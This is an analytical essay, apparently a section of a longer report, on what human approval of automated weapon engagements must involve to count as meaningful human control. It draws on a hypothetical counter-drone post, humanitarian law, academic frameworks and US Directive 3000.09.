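# Human approval and meaningful human control in automated weapon engagement decisions

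## The steps from detecting a target to firing, and where people decide

Military software now detects possible targets, ranks them and proposes a weapon, and a person often has to approve the proposal before anything fires. This approval is meant to keep people in control of decisions to use force. Whether it does depends on what the person could see, how many seconds they had, and whether they had a practical way to refuse. Diplomats, lawyers and officers debate these conditions under the term "meaningful human control". The standard is disputed, but it roughly requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to decide on it and answer for it.

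In this hypothetical example, one operator is on duty at an air-defence post guarding a fuel depot in a country at war. The radar detects a small drone 4 kilometres away, flying straight at the depot at 20 metres per second, so it will arrive in 200 seconds. It will spend the first 100 seconds over empty fields, the next 50 over a village, and the last 50 over open ground. Nobody knows whose drone it is. It may carry explosives, it may be a friendly reconnaissance drone with a dead radio, or it may belong to a land surveyor who has ignored the airspace closure.

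The post has three types of effector (things that can act on a target): a radio jammer, four interceptor drones that ram their targets, and two missiles. Using any of them against a particular target is an engagement. The target drone's speed, at least, is realistic. *Small Drones, Big Problems* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026), a trade-press account of a Pentagon counter-drone handbook, gives a range of 20 to 45 miles per hour for small commercial drones, the top of which is about 20 metres per second.

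### The engagement steps

The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on countering drones, divides the work into detecting, tracking, identifying, deciding, engaging and exploiting the wreck. A slightly finer division is more useful for judging human control: detecting, tracking, classifying, ranking, choosing an effector, approving, firing and assessing.

In the detection step, the radar picks up an echo from the drone, and software separates it from birds and clutter. People made their decisions for this step earlier, when they chose where to put the radar and how faint an echo counts as a contact. According to the U.S. Army manual, no single type of sensor is fully effective, so units combine radar, radio detection, cameras, microphones and soldiers who watch the sky. If the software mistakes the drone for a bird and discards it, the operator never learns of it, and no later approval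 step can correct the error.

In the tracking step, software joins successive position reports into a path. People have little to decide at this point, but an attentive operator may notice if the track jumps from one object to another.

In the *classify* step, software estimates what the object is and whose it is. The screen at the post shows "attack drone, 80 per cent". The U.S. Army manual describes two ways to identify an aircraft. Positive identification uses observed characteristics, such as the aircraft's shape or its answer to an electronic challenge. Procedural identification uses rules about who may fly where, when and at what height. Neither method easily establishes whose drone it is, because both sides may fly the same model. The operator can add evidence the software may lack by turning a camera on the drone or phoning the neighbouring unit to ask whether it has lost one.

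*Rank.* When eight drones approach at once, their order on the screen determines which one the operator looks at first, and perhaps which ones the operator looks at at all. The Pentagon handbook, as reported by Inside Unmanned Systems, describes AI as a tool for sorting, correlating and flagging sensor data, not for deciding what to engage. A ranked list fits that description, but the drone ranked eighth may get no human attention before it arrives, in which case the ranking has in practice determined whether it is engaged.

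*Choose an effector.* An engagement recommendation system proposes which effector to use on which target. Its effector cost model scores each option on price, scarcity and possible harm. The jammer costs almost nothing to use, but it works by breaking the drone's radio link and may have no effect on a drone flying a pre-programmed route. The handbook classes kinetic means (those that act by impact or explosion) as a last resort, with the greatest risk of collateral damage. According to the U.S. Army manual, a jammed drone may also crash and do harm where it falls, which at the post could mean the village.

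The same manual divides "decide" into two decisions: whether there is a need to engage, and then by what method. Designers of approval screens could easily overlook this distinction. Suppose the post's software displays "Interceptor drone against track 1: approve?" That prompt covers only the method, as if the need to engage were already settled. An operator who thinks track 1 is probably friendly has to notice that the prompt is also the only chance to object to the engagement.

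At the approval step, the operator accepts or refuses the engagement. Some designs may also let the operator choose another effector or wait ten seconds while the camera turns.

In the firing step, the interceptor launches and homes in on the drone with its own camera. The machine does nearly everything from this point, though the operator may still be able to call the interceptor off if the designers provided a way and the radio link holds.

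*Assess.* A person or system has to determine whether the engagement worked. Under the U.S. Army manual, other effectors keep tracking the target so that they can engage again if the first shot misses. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the operator's first approval covers a second shot, or the software's default will apply.

Planned attacks follow a much longer version of this sequence. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that target selection in military doctrine is a series of filters that narrow a pool of candidates, rather than a single act of choice. According to Sari, existing software automates particular filters but never the whole series. Sometimes the software informs a decision that is still open, and sometimes it may reduce the operator's role to confirming a result. At the post, five filtering steps come before the approval,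 and the operator may have taken part in none of them.

### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle that runs from sensing to firing. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the usual meanings. A human in the loop takes a direct part in the process. A human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself. A human out of the loop, or off it, has no part in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

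- *In the loop*: semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- *On the loop*: supervised weapons, whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement.
- *Out of the loop*: weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

Definitions of "in the loop" differ slightly. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, which DiNapoli quotes, covers robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The directive's category requires the operator to have selected the target. At the post, software picked out the drone and the operator pressed a button. Pressing the button was certainly a command, but it is harder to call it a selection unless the operator had some real basis for choosing to target this object rather than leave it alone.

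Whether a human is in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out the intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the launch decision but not for the guidance. Similarly, the post's operator is in the loop for approving the interceptor, but not for its final approach and perhaps not for classification. DiNapoli observes that finding a place for ourselves in or on the loop is reassuring, but there is no good reason to be reassured until someone has specified which step the human is in.

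### Approval gate, veto window and pre-authorisation

A specification needs sharper terms than these. The most useful test is what happens if the operator does nothing.

An *approval gate* is a point that the engagement cannot pass until an authorised person approves it. If the post has a gate and the operator is on the telephone or has fainted, the interceptor does not launch and the drone reaches the depot.

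A *veto window* is a set time in which a person can stop an engagement that otherwise goes ahead. For example, a screen might show "Interceptor launches in 10 seconds" with a stop button. If the operator is distracted by a telephone call or still unsure when the ten seconds end, the interceptor launches, so failing to decide has the same effect as agreeing.

*Pre-authorisation* moves the human decision earlier and makes it general. At 18:00 the post's commander approves the engagement of any small drone that comes within 3 kilometres of the depot from the north-east between then and 06:00. At 02:00 the drone comes within that range and the interceptor launches without prompting anyone for approval. The commander, who may be asleep by then, made a decision about a class of objects, an area and a period rather than this particular drone.

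A person is "in the loop" with a gate, "on the loop" with a veto window, and "out of the loop" at the moment of firing with pre-authorisation. One post can combine all three, for example pre-authorisation for the jammer, a veto window for the interceptor and a gate for the missile, so there may be no single answer to whether "the system" has a human in the loop.

The closest equivalent to pre-authorisation in current air-defence practice is the weapons control status, an order that tells crews in advance what they may shoot at. The U.S. Army manual lists three for drones. Under "weapons free", crews engage any drone they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they engage only drones identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or on orders from higher authority. The status therefore largely determines whether the post may fire on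 its unidentified drone. The parallel with pre-authorisation is imperfect because these orders address soldiers, who can still look at the target and decide not to fire. The manual also notes that delegating the authority to engage to lower levels speeds up the response but increases the risk of shooting down friendly drones.

### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, governs what the operator may do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concentrates on three duties under this law. All three apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A post that shoots only at things flying towards it therefore still carries out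 attacks.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A drone carrying a bomb for the enemy is a military objective, but a surveyor's drone is a civilian object even if its flight path looks suspicious.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. If the drone is hostile and already over the village, hitting it may drop burning wreckage on houses, and the operator has to weigh that against the damage the drone would do to the depot. This judgment would have been much easier fifty seconds earlier, when the drone was over the fields.

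*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Turning a camera takes five seconds and is probably feasible, while sending a patrol to look is not.

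Pre-authorisation makes the duty to verify harder to meet. In the ICRC's view, the legal assessment must come before a person activates an autonomous weapon and cover every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period. Sari disagrees about the timing, arguing that the duty applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it at activation. The commander at 18:00 can conclude that drones from the north-east are usually hostile, but cannot verify tonight's drone because it has not taken off yet.

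### Incoming objects and planned attacks

Air defence is the easier case for automation because an incoming missile is a military objective by its nature and cannot surrender. Most of the operational experience comes from air defence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, runs from search to kill assessment without operator input during the engagement, as Sari notes. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

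In planned attacks on people and places, the attacker often has more time than the post's operator, who must decide before the drone arrives. NATO's deliberate targeting process has six phases, in which staff develop a candidate target, check the intelligence, review its legality, rank it against others and confirm, just before the strike, that the target in the sights is the one on the list. Targets that turn up too late for the full process go through a compressed version called dynamic targeting, though even then the attacker can often wait.

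The consequences of errors also differ. At the post, wrongly approving fire destroys a friendly or civilian drone and may drop debris on the village, while wrongly refusing may let an attack burn the depot and kill the people working there. "If in doubt, refuse" is therefore not a safe default in air defence. It is a far better default for a strike on a house, where refusing usually means losing an opportunity and wrongly approving may kill a family.

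The evidence is also weaker in planned attacks. The ICRC stresses that most objects become military objectives only through their use or purpose, which depends on context. It also stresses that a person's protection can change rapidly before a strike, for instance when a fighter surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Sari cites reports that Habsora, an Israeli system that suggests targets, checks whether a flagged telephone is at a given address. A match is evidence of where the telephone is, but not of who is holding it or who else is in the building.

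So a record of safe use against missiles at sea is weak evidence of how well approval works for strikes on houses. The post's case falls between the two, because its target is a machine, but the machine's owner is uncertain and it is above a village.

An operator can press the same button to launch the same interceptor under very different conditions. Suppose the operator approves the launch 40 seconds after detection. In one case, the operator has looked at the camera picture, heard from the neighbouring unit that none of its drones is missing, and knows that choosing the jammer, or doing nothing, would bring no reprimand. In another, the prompt has been up for three seconds, shows a red box and "80 per cent", and is the thirtieth of the night. Anyone who specifies an approval step has to say which of these differences affect whether the approval amounts to control, and that depends on what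 the approval is for.

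## Deciding what human approval is meant to achieve

Suppose the post's commander tells an engineer to "put a human in the loop" before an interceptor drone launches. The engineer could build quite different systems depending on why the commander wants a person there. Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that calls for human control usually skip the question of why and go straight to who should exercise control and when. Davidovic's list of purposes covers AI in general and includes democratic consent. The debate about weapons mostly concerns five purposes: catching machine errors, making legal judgments, keeping someone answerable, respecting the dignity of the people targeted, and preventing escalation.

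To catch errors, the operator needs evidence that the software did not use, such as the camera picture or a neighbouring unit's answer by telephone. Davidovic holds that when safety is the aim, empirical evidence alone should determine where in the process to place a person. If a second operator who only checks tracks catches more mistakes than the operator with the button, the second operator should do the checking. If people catch no mistakes, safety gives no reason to involve them.

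Legal judgment requires different information. Even if the label "hostile" is correct, the operator would need to know where the wreckage is likely to fall and how much fuel is in the tanks to judge whether the attack is proportionate.

Answerability requires a particular person who must explain the decision. Davidovic notes that even an arbitrary assignment of control can serve this purpose if it is clear, though the person probably also needs enough explanation of the system to form a justified belief about its output. A log alone is not enough. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences.

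Dignity puts much tighter limits on the person's position in the process. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), describes life-and-death decisions as a power previously reserved for humans. Davidovic writes that most accounts of dignity require a human to be the final link before a death, so a careful check an hour earlier would not be enough. This matters less at the post, where the target has nobody on board, than in a strike on a house.

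Preventing escalation may require a different person to make the decision. If the drone might belong to a neighbouring state outside the war, the decision should probably go to someone who knows the political situation, and some delay may be useful. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that AI decision aids could lead to escalation by changing how militaries reason about violence and targeting.

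These purposes compete for the same 200 seconds. If the operator refers the decision to headquarters and the answer takes 90 seconds, the drone will have nearly reached the village, and the legal judgment will have become harder. A specification therefore has to say which purposes the approval step serves and which take priority when they conflict. Davidovic also mentions a purpose that few people would state openly in a specification, which is to maintain public trust through the appearance of control, and an approval button could do this well even if it gave the operator no real control.

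### Article 36's proposal

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons policy. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to an apparent conflict in British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little unless someone says how much control is enough.

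The group proposed a legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three parts:

- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason the system suggested this object, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects.
- A human operator starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

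At the post, an approval gate meets the requirement for positive action, unlike a veto window. Under either design, showing only a red box and "80 per cent" would fail the information requirement, because they give no reason for the suggestion.

In a later paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 (2016) based the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. The paper added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that human judgment should be timely, because information about the surroundings goes out of date. In equally complex surroundings, humans have less control over a system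 that operates independently across a larger area or for a longer period.

The 2016 paper also identified a loophole. Under the law of armed conflict, people have to make legal judgments about each "attack", but one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects. If the post's commander describes everything from 18:00 to 06:00 as a single attack, one judgment at 18:00 covers every drone that arrives that night. Article 36 worried that autonomous weapons would encourage people to stretch the definition of an attack in this way. The worry seems justified, because a rule of "one approval per attack" is only as strict as that definition. A specification should state what each approval covers, for example a single track.

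### Safeguard, bearer of responsibility and moral agent

Article 36 left open how much control each kind of weapon needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) tried to specify this in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, starting from three roles they think a human must always keep.

As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. The argument for this role holds even if machines are more accurate than people on average, because a machine could still make disastrous mistakes that a person would have prevented. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches, an error no human observer would make.

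The person acts as an "accountability attractor", which makes it possible to assign criminal responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon picks an unlawful target because of a bizarre perceptual error, the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it, and so can the programmers and manufacturers. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the suggestion that the state could pay compensation instead, because compensation does not punish an individual.

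The third role, "moral agency enactor", is meant to protect dignity by having a moral agent make decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces a decision to take a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Testing an approval screen can't settle this dispute, but someone who accepts Burri's view can drop the dignity purpose and keep the other two roles.

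To turn the roles into rules, they use a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals set in advance, with no further human involvement.

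An approval gate corresponds to level 3, a veto window to level 4 and pre-authorisation to level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a treaty rule that would make level 1 or 2 the default for all weapons, so even an ordinary approval gate would be an exception that states had to agree on.

They would allow level 3 for planned strikes, where people chose the target earlier and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. They would also allow it for attacks on people in places where no civilians are present, such as deserts or the high seas. They would allow level 4 only for purely defensive systems that engage objects. They would rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that each targeting decision can still be reliably traced to a person. They express the exceptions as "if-then" rules, which depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how predictably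 it behaves.

The post is defensive and its targets are objects, which favours level 4. But their sample rule for level 4 also requires a "sufficiently structured" setting, and a village under the flight path makes that doubtful. The safer reading is that the interceptor needs at least a gate. To reach level 2, the screen would have to offer the operator a choice of tracks instead of asking for approval of track 1. That is a small software change, but whether it makes operators think more would have to be tested, because the scale does not measure it.

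Military users sometimes want a higher level of human control too. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile, which worked only in an autonomous mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the philosophy of moral responsibility instead of the scale of human involvement. They draw on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an action if it came from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. They apply this view to a larger process made up of the weapon, its operators and the organisation around them, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human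 control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. They define the factual half as requiring that the system would report children if they were at the target and would not if they were absent, so a correct report in the actual case is not enough. They give the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but which researchers found was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

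The post's software could fail in the same way. If most hostile drones in its training data came from the north-east, it might label anything from the north-east as hostile. That label may well be correct for tonight's drone, but the software would have given the same label to the surveyor. The other half of tracking is responding to what people care about. If the commander wants to spare civilian drones and the software has no category for them, the system cannot respond to that reason, however good its radar is.

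*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the machine's limits well but assume the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the machine because they lack training. Although they all act in good faith, none of them has both kinds of understanding, so the condition is not met.

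Neither condition requires a decision just before firing. On this account, an operator's approval is not sufficient for control, because the operator may lack information or options. It may also be unnecessary if commanders deploy a well-understood weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, which is why the commander is culpable.

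The phrase "at least one person" is a weakness for someone designing an approval step, because an engineer in a distant office might satisfy the tracing condition while the operator understands nothing. That may be enough to hold someone answerable, but it will not help the operator catch an error during an engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this by giving operators a duty to check in advance whether the system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check feasible. At the start of a shift, before any engagement, the operator at the post should be able to check whether the link for calling back an interceptor works.

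### Proposals to replace the phrase

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, calls for a taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) summarises the proposal as asking policymakers to state the purpose, type and target of human involvement, where the target is what exactly the policy governs. "To catch misidentified friendly drones, an operator checks the camera picture before each interceptor launch" states all three, while "A human approves engagements" leaves out much of this. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, an overview of research sponsored by the British defence ministry, also notes that the reasons for human involvement vary between uses and types of system.

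Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes "mindful" human control. Holland Michel considers "meaningful" vague and too passive, because a user can have a kill switch and never think about using it. A mindful user is present, undistracted and aware of being tired, biased or short of information. Investigators could ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted or dismissed the machine uncritically.

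Holland Michel's proposal identifies something that lists of equipment and procedures miss, but it is harder to use as a requirement than Holland Michel suggests. A log can record that the operator opened the camera picture, but not that the operator thought about it. Holland Michel also writes that "It is impossible to rush a mindful act", which is a problem when the operator has 200 seconds. The most usable part of the proposal is an interface that requires the user, before approving an attack, to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near the target.

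In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "command" to "control". They cite Australian military doctrine, which assigns responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership to command, and treats control as a narrower authority concerned with carrying out orders. They argue that the term "control" rests on an assumption that machines are simple and humans micromanage them. They expect that, as machines become more autonomous, the human role will resemble "mission command", in which a leader sets the intent, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest.

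This describes the commander's work at 18:00 fairly well but is less help with the operator's work at 02:00. Mission command relies on subordinates who share an understanding of the task and can be held responsible for how they use their initiative. An interceptor drone cannot be held responsible, so responsibility for whatever the commander delegates to it either stays with the commander or disappears. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines.

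### Objections to the standard

Critics have called "meaningful human control" too vague from the start. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone spelled out the elements of control, and that "meaningful" was meant to open that discussion. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the ambiguity helped states with opposed views to talk. This was a good defence in 2016, but it is weaker ten years later. Holland Michel observes that the word has lost meaning the more states have argued over it, and diplomats have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is no easier to test. An engineer can still work without a worldwide definition, given conditions for one post that two inspectors would judge the same way.

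Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that strict versions of the standard are "bans in disguise". If control requires a human to take part or supervise while the weapon operates, any weapon that operates without one fails by definition. Article 36 openly called for a ban, so "in disguise" is a little unfair to it. Wood mainly argues that people can exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and against what a weapon operates. Someone who sets an office thermostat in the morning controls the temperature all day without touching it again. If the room is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the person who set the thermostat forgot something but still had control. Wood calls systems controlled in this way "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading".

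The thermostat analogy works best when the person who sets the limits can predict what will happen within them. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept advance limits if they are tight enough, so the disagreement is partly about how tight they must be. Pre-authorising the interceptors for ten minutes, after every neighbouring unit has confirmed that its drones are on the ground, looks much like setting a thermostat, but pre-authorising them for twelve hours does not. Wood also assumes that states and developers act in good faith, but someone auditing an approval step cannot assume this.

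Some critics go further and argue that control lies mainly in design and command and that the person at the trigger adds little. Decisions made months earlier, such as how the classifier was trained and what the screen shows, do largely determine what the operator can do. But the people making those decisions cannot use information that arrives later, such as a telephone call from the neighbouring unit. Good design and command make a late check possible and sometimes unnecessary, but not merely because they came first.

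The most uncomfortable objection to human approval is that people may do worse than machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that robots without fear or anger might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he also warned of daunting technical problems. In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) explore having AI control humans, rather than the usual reverse. At the post, for example, software could block an operator from firing at a drone that has just identified itself as friendly.

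If approval exists only to catch errors, this objection could succeed, and a later section covers the evidence on how well people catch them. The objection is much weaker if approval is also meant to provide answerability or protect dignity, which do not depend on accuracy. The comparison itself may also mislead. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors with autonomous weapons will probably come from chains of human and machine mistakes. It is therefore more useful to compare whole arrangements: the software alone, with this approval step, and with a better one.

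### Five conditions to test

The theories disagree about when a person has to act, but they overlap considerably on what a person needs in order to decide. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which combines earlier proposals into one framework, identifies several ways in which awareness fails: the controller does not understand the system, trusts it too much, or lacks knowledge of the surroundings. For an approval step, the common ground comes down to five conditions, each of which an inspector can check:

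- **Understanding.** The approver knows what the system can do and when it tends to fail. The inspector can show the approver a few cases, including a friendly drone with a dead radio, and ask what the software will recommend.
- **Information.** The approver can see why the system made this recommendation, what is near the target, and at least one piece of evidence that does not come from the classifier. The inspector can reconstruct what was on the screen at the moment of approval.
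- **Time.** After the machine's own steps, enough seconds remain to carry out the checks that the specification requires. The inspector can measure this with a stopwatch.
- **Power to refuse.** A refusal stops the engagement, and the approver has the authority to refuse and does not face punishment for a reasonable refusal. The inspector can have someone refuse in an exercise and watch what the software and the superiors do.
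- **Answerability.** A named person, who knows it in advance, must explain the decision and had the other four conditions when making it. The inspector can ask for the name before the shift starts.

Some purposes require more than the five conditions. If approval is meant to protect dignity, the approver has to be the last link before the use of force. If it is meant to limit escalation, the approver needs political information and enough seniority to act on it. An operator can meet all five conditions and still press the button without thinking, which is the problem that "mindful" control addresses. Experiments are needed to show whether people actually exercise the control that the conditions make possible.

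### Whether to combine the conditions into a score

A procurement office comparing several systems may want a single score for each. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, offer one for cyber weapons. They rate each system from 0 to 1 on the extent to which the deploying state understands it (weighted 0.25), can predict it (0.25), can override it (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10), then add up the weighted ratings.

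Their pass mark is the total of an imaginary borderline system. It depends on how likely the target is to be civilian and on how much military advantage must outweigh the harm. If the probability that the target is civilian is 0.85 and the required ratio of advantage to harm is 15, the pass mark is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.875. Now take a system with full marks on everything except one dimension, where it scores zero:

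| Dimension scored zero | Total | Passes 0.875? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.75 | No |
| Prediction | 0.75 | No |
| Override | 0.70 | No |
| Time | 0.90 | Yes |
| Audit | 0.90 | Yes |

A zero for time means that the deployer can see an action only as it becomes irreversible. The system still passes, although nobody could have stopped the action. For a wholly civilian target, the pass mark rises to 0.98 and both of these systems fail, but that change depends on the target, not on whether anyone had time to intervene.

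Under Nayak and colleagues' scoring, high scores on other dimensions can make up for a zero on one. They note that raising one score never lowers the total, so "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total", which is true but does not prevent this. A system with 0.60 on override and full marks elsewhere totals 0.88 and passes, though the borderline system has about 0.93 on override. They partly recognise this problem and also require a separate check of each dimension. Any system that matches the borderline system on every dimension reaches the pass mark, so once that check is in place the total no longer affects which systems pass.

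The weights and scores are also uncertain. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative and found no published expert survey to base them on. They also had three instances of a language model score the same cases independently. The three sets of scores were close, and all put the eleven real cyber operations far below the pass mark, as the original scores had. But the only system that had originally passed, a hypothetical one designed to do so, dropped from 0.91 to between 0.80 and 0.82, which is a fail.

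A minimum for each condition suits an approval step better than a weighted sum, because strength in one condition usually cannot make up for the absence of another. Understanding, information and the power to refuse, for example, are useless to an operator who has no time to use them. Answerability is a partial exception, since an operator might still catch an error even if nobody will ever question their decision. If catching errors were the only purpose, a designer could reasonably accept a low score for answerability in exchange for a better camera. Scores may still help in choosing between two designs that meet every minimum.

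## What law and military policy require

Neither US military policy nor any weapons treaty in force requires a person to approve each engagement. People who work with these weapons often believe the opposite. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that US policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this statement simply wrong and uses it as an example of how often military leaders misunderstand the policy. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS news report from the summer of 2026, quotes a Pentagon official making much the same claim, that people had "always been in the loop" whenever the military used autonomous capabilities.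 The official attributed this to Directive 3000.09, whose text does not contain the phrase "in the loop".

The law of armed conflict constrains the operator's post by requiring feasible checks, but it does not require an approval button. No rule about approval forbids a designer from saving five seconds by removing the operator's chance to turn the camera. But if that check was feasible and would have revealed a surveyor's drone, the people who planned the attack may have breached their duty to take precautions. Sari reads the duty to verify as applying to the actual object under attack, and on that reading the law comes fairly close to requiring a late check whenever there is time for one.

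Orders can also be stricter than general policy. Rules of engagement or a weapons control status may reserve the decision to fire for a particular officer, and those orders bind the operator on duty. But they vary between operations, and a commander can relax them within hours. An engineer who needs to know what the approval step must do in every deployment has to look at standing policy, and the most detailed public example is from the United States.

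### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

This wording is open to broad interpretation. The weapon must be designed to make judgment possible, but the sentence does not require anyone to exercise it at a given moment. A commander's judgment counts as well as an operator's, so an order given at 18:00 could be enough. "The use of force" might refer to one interceptor launch or to a whole night of them. The glossary does not define "appropriate".

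The term "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's primer quotes a US government paper that describes the term as flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The same paper explains that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. This position is reasonable for a department that buys weapons as different as ship-defence guns and homing missiles, but it doesn't help inspectors much, because they can't fail a design for insufficient judgment without first deciding how much is sufficient.

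Other paragraphs are more concrete:

- The weapon must complete engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
- The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
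- The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment.
- Testing must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts.

The system at the post would break the interface rule if the operator approved one interceptor and it launched a second after a miss, when the screen had not indicated that it would. A screen that showed only a red box and "80 per cent" might pass. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, but those personnel could be engineers rather than the operator. Of the five conditions for an approval step, the directive covers understanding fairly well, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not address what happens to an operator who refuses.

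### What falls outside the directive

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for engagement recommendation systems. The software at the post connects directly to the interceptor, so it is presumably part of a weapon system. A program may well not be part of one if it gives a planning staff a list of buildings to strike and officers then pass the list to an aircrew by other means.

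CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this boundary is out of date and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. The case for this is strong if the aim is to govern the decision, because the aircraft that drops the bomb may be conventional. The drawback is that the definition could be too broad. A map display that highlights radar contacts also influences what people attack, and if the definition covered it, reviewers would probably have too much minor software to examine.

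Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive, as an internal Pentagon policy, does not bind the CIA, and regards it as an inadequate substitute for a treaty. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive mostly determines who has to approve a weapon and what they have to check.

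### Which weapons need senior review

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends first on whether the directive classes it as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or fully autonomous. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous because it can engage targets without further input, even though its operators can halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a single target or a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not all aircraft of one model.

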